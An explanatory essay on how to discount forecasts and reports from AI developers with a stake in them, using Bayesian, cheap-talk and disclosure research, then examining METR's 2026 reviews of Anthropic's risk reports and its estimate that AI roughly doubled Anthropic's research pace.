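The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer would say this if it were true, divided by the probability that it would say it if it were false. The calculation has five steps:

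1. Write down the odds before the developer speaks, here 1.5.
2. Estimate how often a developer in this position would say "gradual" if takeoff were in fact going to be gradual, here 90 percent.
3. Estimate how often it would say "gradual" if takeoff were going to be rapid, here 70 percent, because its interests favour that answer.
4. Divide the first percentage by the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29.
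5. Multiply the odds by the ratio and turn the result back into a probability. The new odds are 1.93, and 1.93 ÷ 2.93 is 66 percent.

The developer's statement moves the listener's estimate by 6 points. A disinterested expert who also said "gradual" 90 percent of the time when it is true, but only 20 percent of the time when it is false, would move the same listener to 87 percent. The table varies only the estimate in step 3.

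| Chance of saying "gradual" when takeoff will be rapid | Likelihood ratio of "gradual" | Belief in gradual takeoff after "gradual" | Belief in gradual takeoff after "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (disinterested expert) | 4.5 | 87% | 16% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 77% | 20% |
| 70% (interested developer) | 1.29 | 66% | 33% |
| 80% | 1.13 | 63% | 43% |
| 90% (says it regardless) | 1 | 60% | 60% |

If a developer would say "gradual" equally often whether or not progress will be gradual, its statement gives listeners no evidence, even if it happens to be right. The developer's sincerity doesn't affect the calculation. The 70 percent covers lies, motivated reasoning, selection and selective publication, because the listener only needs to know how often developers would say "gradual" if it were false.

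To estimate that number, a listener can start with the disinterested expert's answers and ask how often the developer's interests would turn a "rapid" into a "gradual". Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, use a formula of this kind for research papers. Suppose that in 100 cases of rapid takeoff the expert would say "rapid" 80 times, and that the developer's interests would reverse 50 of those 80 answers. The developer would then say "gradual" 70 times. The same pressure would reverse some mistaken answers of "rapid" when takeoff is gradual, which raises the 90 percent in step 2 to about 96. That moves the listener's final estimate only from 66 to 67 percent, so step 3 matters more.

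If the interested developer says "rapid" instead, the listener's belief in gradual takeoff falls from 60 to 33 percent. This fall is much larger than the rise because the developer's interests made "gradual" the expected answer. By the listener's estimates, this developer says "gradual" 82 percent of the time, so the frequent small rises balance the rare large falls.

The 33 percent figure assumes a company that gains when people believe in gradual takeoff. It doesn't apply to the warnings of 2026, because Anthropic, with a share sale approaching, probably gained from belief in rapid progress. Suppose a company in Anthropic's position would warn of a rapid takeoff 90 percent of the time if one were coming and 60 percent of the time if not. Its warning should then lower belief in gradual takeoff only from 60 to 50 percent.

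Agreement between companies is easy to overcount. Suppose five developers with the same interest all say "gradual". A listener who treats their statements as independent and multiplies the odds by 1.29 five times reaches 84 percent, almost as high as the disinterested expert's statement would justify. The listener should instead ask how likely the second company is to say "gradual" given that the first already has. If the same investors and regulators influence both, the answer might be 97 percent when the claim is true and 95 percent when it is false, a ratio of only 1.02. Four more companies like that raise belief from 66 to 68 percent. If the second company said "rapid" instead, belief would fall from 66 to 54 percent.

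### Expressing the discount as a percentage

The developer in the example moves the listener 6 points where the expert would move them 27, an epistemic discount of 78 percent. That discount depends on where the listener starts. With the same two sources, it is 87 percent for someone who begins at 20 percent and 73 percent for someone who begins at 90 percent. The likelihood ratio is the same for all three listeners, so it is the better number to write down and argue about.

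People who borrow a discount from published research should check what it measures. Barrios and colleagues asked economists and 1,500 American adults how far they trusted the findings of various papers, then told them about a conflict of interest and asked again. From the answers they estimated that a conflicted paper is worth 39 percent less than one without a conflict. But they compared readers' final beliefs, not how far those beliefs moved. A listener who took 39 percent off the expert's 87 would end at 53 percent, below the 60 they started from, and would be treating the developer's assurance as evidence against what it claims. Even a worthless source would leave the listener at 60, which is a discount of only 31 percent on that scale.

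Barrios and colleagues also found that the size of a payment mattered less than whether there was one. Trust in a paper on a trading strategy fell by 37 percent when its author had received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company, and by 44 percent when the fee was $1 million. Specialists were more lenient towards their own field. For the trading paper, the $1 million fee reduced trust by 15 percent among financial economists and by 36 percent among economists who study industrial competition. The competition economists were more lenient towards a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness. AI researchers may likewise be too lenient towards colleagues at AI companies.

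### Forecasts in years

When a developer gives a number, such as six years for the length of takeoff, its bias matters in two ways. It shifts the forecast, and because nobody knows the size of the shift, it also makes the forecast less informative. Both effects appear in this formula:

new estimate = m + t² ÷ (t² + s² + v²) × (r − b − m)

- m is the listener's estimate before hearing the forecast, and t is its spread (the standard deviation).
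- r is the developer's forecast, and s is the spread of the random error that even an unbiased forecaster would make.
- b is the amount by which the listener expects the developer's interests to lengthen the forecast, and v is the spread of the listener's uncertainty about that amount.

The term in brackets is the gap between the corrected forecast and the listener's own estimate. The fraction is the share of that gap the listener should close.

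Suppose the listener expects a takeoff of 3 years, with a spread of 2, and the developer forecasts 6 years, with a random error of 1. If the developer is unbiased, the listener should move 4/5 of the way from 3 years to 6, ending at 5.4. If the developer's interests add about 1.5 years to the forecast, give or take 2, the listener should subtract 1.5 from the forecast and move only 4/9 of the way from 3 years to 4.5, ending at about 3.7. The listener is also less certain in this case, with a remaining spread of 1.5 years instead of 0.9.

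Listeners often remember the shift and forget the uncertainty. If they subtract the 1.5 years but still treat the forecast as precise, they end at 4.2 years, half a year too high. Sometimes they may not know which way commercial interests bias a claim, as with Amodei's claim that progress could outrun human control. They should then set b to zero and keep v large, which moves them towards the forecast, to 4.3 years in the example, but less than if they trusted it fully.

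A reassuring forecast can make a listener more worried. If the developer above had forecast 4 years, longer than the listener's own estimate of 3, the corrected forecast would be 2.5 years and the listener's estimate would fall to about 2.8. It would fall because a developer with that much reason to say "slow" would have given a longer forecast if it could.

More research by the same developer would barely change the listener's estimate. Even if the developer eliminated the random error in its forecasts, the estimate would rise only from 3.67 to 3.75 years, because the uncertainty about bias would remain. Collecting forecasts from several companies that share a bias has the same limit. The listener would gain more from learning about the bias, for example by comparing the company's earlier forecasts with what happened.

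The formula is exact when the listener's uncertainty and the errors follow bell curves and are independent of each other. A bell curve with a mean of 3 years and a spread of 2 gives a 7 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than zero years, so a careful user would work with the logarithm of the number of years.

### When the developer expects a discount

The formula assumes the developer's bias stays the same whatever listeners do. But a developer who knows listeners will subtract 1.5 years can add another 1.5, and listeners who expect that will subtract 3. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out where this escalation ends. In its model, an adviser knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, and the listener knows what the adviser wants.

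In the usual textbook example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses a number and loses the square of its distance from the truth. The adviser wants the listener to choose a number slightly above the truth, by an amount called the bias, and loses the square of the distance between the listener's choice and that preferred number. If 0 stands for an instant takeoff and 1 for one that lasts ten years, a developer with a bias of 0.05 wants listeners to expect a takeoff half a year longer than the true one.

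Exact forecasts can't survive in this situation. If listeners believed them, the developer would add half a year every time, and listeners would learn to stop believing them. But the developer can still credibly say which of a few ranges the truth lies in. At a bias of 0.05 at most three messages survive, with cut-points near 0.13 and 0.47:

- "less than 1.3 years", after which listeners expect about 0.7 years
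- "between 1.3 and 4.7 years", after which they expect 3.0
- "more than 4.7 years", after which they expect 7.3

The developer has no reason to lie about the range. Suppose it knows that takeoff will last one year, so it wants listeners to expect 1.5 years. If it reports the true range, they will expect 0.7 years, which is 0.8 too low, but if it reports the next range up, they will expect 3.0 years, which is 1.5 too high. The developer would prefer a smaller exaggeration, but no available message would produce one, so it reports the true range.

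The ranges get wider towards the answer the developer prefers, so its most reassuring message is also its vaguest. Even so, the three messages remove about 81 percent of the listener's uncertainty, measured as variance. At a bias of 0.1, only two messages are credible, and they remove 63 percent. At 0.2 there are still two, but they remove only 27 percent. At 0.25 or more, which here means wanting listeners to be wrong by at least two and a half years, nothing the developer says is informative. In general, N messages can be credible only if 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than 1. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and fixed errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

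Unlike this adviser, real developers can lose their reputation if they are caught lying, and listeners know only roughly what the developers want. Still, the model suggests that broad statements are more reliable than precise ones. If a developer has only a small stake in what listeners believe, "years rather than months" may be informative even when "six years" is not.

### What silence means

Checkable facts are different, because a developer can withhold them but can't safely invent them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on advice from interested parties into these two cases, claims that can't be checked and facts that can. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, was one of the first to analyze the second. He imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. Milgrom shows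 that buyers will assume the worst about anything concealed, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

Suppose ten AI companies have each measured what share of serious faults they repair before releasing their next model, and the true shares are 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 100. If nobody publishes, outsiders will assume the average, 55 percent. The five companies above that figure gain by publishing. The average of the silent companies is then 30 percent, so those at 40 and 50 publish too. That leaves an average of 20, so the company at 30 publishes, and then the one at 20. Only the company at 10 stays silent, and everyone can infer from its silence that its share is the lowest.

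Milgrom's argument depends on outsiders knowing that a company is holding something back. Suppose instead that each company has only a 50 percent chance of having measured its share. A silent company might then have nothing to report, and outsiders should assume its share is about 46 percent. Companies that measured 40 percent or less can now stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them from companies that never measured. A developer that would rather not publish a bad figure also has a reason not to measure it.

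The argument also assumes that publishing itself has no drawbacks. A developer may keep a result secret because it would help rivals or people who want to misuse the model, so its silence is weaker evidence of bad news. The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which news is bad. If a company stops publishing how much AI speeds up its research, the figure may have become low enough to worry investors or high enough to worry regulators.

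Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and finds that the salesman will show the most favourable ones. The buyer should therefore assume that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. The same reasoning applies to a developer that publishes three encouraging charts out of fifty.

Before drawing conclusions from a company's silence, a listener should find out whether the company has the figure and could publish it safely. Anthropic has published one poll of how much AI helps its research staff, so outsiders know it can produce that number. Its silence in a later year would therefore mean more than the silence of a company that has never run a poll.

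### Disclosing the interest

A company can also disclose its interest and let listeners correct for it themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how well this works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students played either advisers or guessers. Advisers examined jars of coins closely, knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read a suggestion, and earned more the closer their guesses were to the true value.

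Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The experimenters told only half of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses about the arrangement, in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
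|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4, while the gap between suggestions and guesses grew by less than $2.50, an increase that chance could explain. The guessers ended up less accurate than they would have been without the disclosure. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

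The coin experiment has a flaw. Students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, though individual guesses were more scattered. A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, avoided this problem. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,138 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, a rise of about $19,000, but the guessers increased their discount by only about $14,000. They earned over a third less per house when they knew about the conflict, although the rise in their average guess was too small to rule out chance.

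Later research supports the effect on advisers under some conditions. *Nothing to Declare* reports three further experiments. In the first, according to Medical Xpress (2014), 97 pairs played an online dot-counting game, and disclosure again made the advice more biased. But disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, because some then did. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews her own experiments with working advisers and concludes that professional norms determine the effect of disclosure, which improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm was self-interest.

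Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect or listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, because advisers knew a narrow range for the true value and gave advice outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier result, though the article declares no conflict of interest. The reply is still good, and it applies to takeoff forecasts, because an executive who predicts a gradual takeoff can always claim to have meant it, and nobody can show otherwise for years.

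Knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't always help people resist its influence. In one of the experiments that Sah describes, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When an adviser with a hidden stake recommended the worse lottery, 52 percent took it. When the adviser disclosed the stake in writing, 81 percent did. They trusted the advice less, but followed it because they felt awkward about denying the adviser a reward. When a third party disclosed the stake instead, the figure fell back to 52 percent. A legislator meeting a chief executive in person might feel the same pressure, though people reading the executive's views in a newspaper don't.

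Disclosing a bias can also make a speaker more persuasive. Sah describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74 percent of the men chose surgery, compared with 65 percent when he didn't, because the admission made him seem more expert. An executive who says "of course I'm biased, I build these systems" may gain trust in the same way.

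More generally, people adjust too little for the quality of their source. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 48 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed good and 32 percent when the adviser seemed poor, which is still two thirds as far. Listeners in the coin and house experiments also moved in the right direction but not far enough, which is a good reason to work out the discount on paper.

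Some people make the opposite mistake and discount too much. Sah, citing Sah and Feiler (2020), warns that listeners may penalise an adviser for disclosing a conflict and so ignore good advice. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated and extended the original experiment and found that disclosure may hurt people in the many cases where an adviser with a conflict gives unbiased advice anyway. In his experiments, a second, unbiased adviser made the most difference to how well people did.

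### What needs no discount

Dismissing a developer means giving everything it publishes a likelihood ratio of 1, so that none of it counts as evidence. A discount, by contrast, applies only to what a listener has to take on trust. It isn't needed for arguments the listener can check, or for a benchmark score that someone else has reproduced. A listener who has checked an argument or result shouldn't then count the developer's endorsement of it as further evidence.

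The choice of which results to publish is harder to check. Suppose a test comes out favourably 60 percent of the time if takeoff will be gradual and 20 percent of the time if it will be rapid. One favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the listener's confidence in gradual takeoff from 60 to 82 percent. But if the developer ran five independent tests and would have published only the best result, it had a 99 percent chance of at least one favourable result if takeoff will be gradual and a 67 percent chance if it will be rapid. The same result, though genuine, then raises the listener's confidence only to 69 percent. If the developer announces its tests in advance and publishes them all, the listener doesn't have to guess how many there were.

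In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, readers' trust in a paper on ride-sharing rose by 4 percent when the paper used public data. When the data belonged to a company, trust fell by 27 percent if the finding suited the industry and by 13 percent if it did not. The survey also described a study of a payments platform that used a credit card company's data. Trust rose by 12 percent when readers learned that the company had given up its right to review the paper before circulation. It fell by 52 percent, the largest drop in the survey, when they learned that the company had kept that right.

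## Checking a developer's report: Anthropic and METR in 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, checked Anthropic's account of its own progress three times in 2026. Anthropic showed METR a great deal of unpublished material, and METR let the company review its findings before each release. No other outside body has tested a developer's claims about its own rate of progress so fully.

### The February report and its staff survey

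Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. It used AI research as a stand-in for the other fields because it understands AI research best. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the model was not close to automating dangerous research elsewhere.

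Anthropic could no longer show this with tests, because its models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

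In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Sixteen such answers can support "probably not", but they do not establish Anthropic's claim that the risk was "very low".

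The survey's wording also encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the top of the form that the survey would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff can judge such capabilities well, especially what a model they have barely used might do with better tools.

Five of the 16 at first gave an answer higher than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or rated the model's chances lower on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the high answers can bias a survey even without pressure. If four people misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low, a company that questions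 only the people with high answers will correct the first two mistakes and miss the other two.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly answered a different question, but still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer. One answer in 16 makes little difference to the average, but counting it as a no allowed Anthropic to report a unanimous result. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and prepared an updated review on that assumption.

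METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because AI could not fully automate research. AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any researcher being replaced, and a survey about replacing researchers would not detect this.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that Anthropic had not relied on. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use exists only for released models. When only a company's staff can use a model, outsiders have little besides the company's account.

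### The August report and the factor of 2

Anthropic published its next Risk Report, a 186-page document, on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less confidence than before, partly because its best tests of models' ability to automate research no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

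That number matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version in force since July sets two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the acceleration.

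METR read a private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

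A rough calculation shows how poorly the public wording, "not yet", described the chance that the true value was already above 2. If the estimate of 1.97 has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), that chance is 46 percent. If a cautious reader lowers the estimate to 1.8, because Anthropic thought its own figure was probably too high, the chance is still 25 percent.

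METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so Anthropic could not show that it was below the threshold by showing that its models were safe.

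### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a broader study on the same day, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It learned when each one had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place them on the same timeline as released models.

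Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures behind that judgment vary a good deal:

| Estimate | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | Anthropic's progress in October 2026 and its earlier pace | Overall judgment, including redacted evidence |
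| 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Progress since October 2025 and the earlier pace | Capability index, main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same | The index under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | The same | The index when it includes models from all developers |
| About 12 | Staff members' speed with and without AI | Informal polls of staff in October |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR found that most of the alternatives that produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9 fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

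METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

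Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers cannot see several key intermediate measures, the estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

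The reason for the redactions is believable, because a rival would want to know about a method that speeds up research. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since the redactions protect it from outside criticism of its figures. METR had seen the hidden evidence, so the redactions could not mislead it, but its readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so that evidence does not settle the matter.

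Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. Larsen and Dean want an independent auditor to verify this split. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

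### How the capability index works

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A simple average would not work, because developers stop using old tests once their models pass them and no model takes every test. The index instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results. In its usual form the equation is

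expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 0.1, a model should score 73 percent when its ability is 10 points above the difficulty, 95 percent when it is 30 points above, and 98 percent when it is 40 points above.

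A ten-point gain in ability therefore raises the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the scale but by only about 3 near the top. When the equation converts scores back into abilities, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated ability by 0.4 index points at a score of 50 percent and by about 5 at 98 percent. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's graph as showing growth of 29 index points a year since October 2025, which implies about 15 a year before that. At the newer pace, a 5-point error in estimated ability equals about two months of progress. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to saturation, where this problem is worst.

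Another weakness of the scale is that it can compare the difficulty of two tests only through models that took both. Suppose that last year's best model solved half of an old test and this year's solves half of a harder one. The gain in ability equals the difference in difficulty between the tests. If nearly all the models that took both passed the old test easily or failed the harder one badly, their scores give little information about the size of that difference. An analyst who assumes that it is 30 points will find twice as much progress as one who assumes 15, from the same scores. This helps to explain why the estimate was so sensitive to assumptions about how difficulty is distributed.

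The index also covers only tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. It is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can choose a research direction or notice that a result is wrong, the abilities that would matter most if AI took over the research.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, AI may not be the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused that speedup, and nobody suggested that they had. Anthropic showed no such speedup until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-off benefit from the same training method a year later.

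METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reads the assessment as attributing most of the continuing speed to AI, and notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. The public can therefore examine nostalgebraist's evidence for one explanation but must take METR's word for the other. METR's judgment deserves weight because METR saw data that nostalgebraist did not, but METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain.

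A larger model could also have caused a jump. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the model might have used more computation than the earlier trend would predict, in which case later models could fall back to a slower pace. It also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. METR's finding on computation counts against the first suggestion, as do the newer unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. A mixture of the two is still possible, because dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the graph well.

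Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold of dramatic acceleration. The published figures don't quite establish that. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest pace the company sustained before AI mattered much. METR notes that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its fastest sustained pace was 15 percent above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.65 under the policy's definition. Cotra may still be right, since the redacted evidence could support a higher figure, and the policy also counts acceleration the company expects.

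### Why staff reports can mislead

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They had actually taken 19 percent longer with AI.

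The slowdown found in the trial may not apply to newer AI tools. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up that used them. Programmers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out an effect of zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the study that they did not want to do without AI.

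That kind of selection can hide a real benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the other six. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to eight. If the programmer submits only those six, because they would be bearable without AI, the trial will find that AI has no effect. By 2026 the controlled trial was probably underestimating the benefit of AI, which programmers themselves had overestimated in 2025.

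Anthropic's staff have reported steadily larger speed-ups from AI. *wunan's shortform* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure, a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. A company poll of research staff this spring gave a median of about 4x. By October, staff voting with emoji reactions in Slack gave an average of about 12x. Commenters doubted even the early figures, partly because of METR's first trial. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research thought the 4x figure very unlikely if read literally. That reading would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

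Cotra works out how a large speed-up for staff and a much smaller one for the company might both be real. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation. If each had contributed equally and computation kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. Cotra allows for algorithms improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to do 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and Cotra estimates that researchers would now have to do about 10 times as much work.

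That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match only weakly supports either number. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumptions. If output rose with the cube root of researchers' work instead of the square root, tripling output would take 27 times as much work.

Staff can also understate what AI does. The February survey asked about a threshold that the company was trying to rule out, while the Slack polls asked people how much faster they felt, so the two sets of answers could err in different directions. The errors may depend more on the form of the question and the consequences of the answer than on whether the respondent is optimistic about AI.

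### Which way Anthropic leaned

Anthropic's statements in the second half of 2026 leaned in different directions, which they should not have done if the company simply wanted to sound reassuring or simply wanted to sound impressive. In August, its formal report put the company on the reassuring side of a factor of 2. A month later, Amodei warned that AI was advancing drastically faster. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration.

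The purpose of each document may explain the pattern better than any general wish to reassure or alarm. The company uses a Risk Report to measure itself against its own rules, and exceeding a threshold brings more work and scrutiny. In February, for example, Anthropic accepted that if it became less confident about Opus 4.6's limits, it would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive. An essay in favour of legislation is stronger if the danger is close. Lawyers have good reason to mention every risk in a share filing, since investors can sue over one the company left out.

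The gap between the private and public versions in August is the best evidence of bias here, because it does not require anyone to guess at motives. It does not show that Anthropic lied, since the company's private central estimate was also below 2 and the public sentence reported what the company thought most likely. But the public version was mildly selective, because it left out the company's doubt and the possibility that the company had already crossed the threshold.

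There are several innocent explanations. Anthropic may have kept the figure vague to avoid telling rivals how fast it was moving, though "roughly two" would have revealed little more. It may also have used a different baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI, not with its past speed. If METR's overall figure of 2 is right, and so is its guess that AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would be making it only 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A company whose research speed had doubled could then truthfully report that AI had not doubled it.

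The August report also covered an earlier period, describing models as of 15 July, while METR was still collecting data in late October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Anthropic's later estimates, which were at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for a newer, smaller model. The figure reached 1.9 only when METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who could see only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change.

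Some outsiders with much less at stake had expected even less acceleration than Anthropic reported. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected much either. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff has AI automating research gradually, wrote afterwards that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects full automation of AI research sooner. He is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

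This makes it less likely that Anthropic's warnings about speed were mere salesmanship. The company knew more than the outsiders, and its view was closer to what METR found. But METR relied on Anthropic's data, and the public part of its analysis dates the change to October 2025, whereas Amodei dated it to the summer of 2026. Anthropic also stood to gain financially from the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest share sale ever, and investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline its requests for data.

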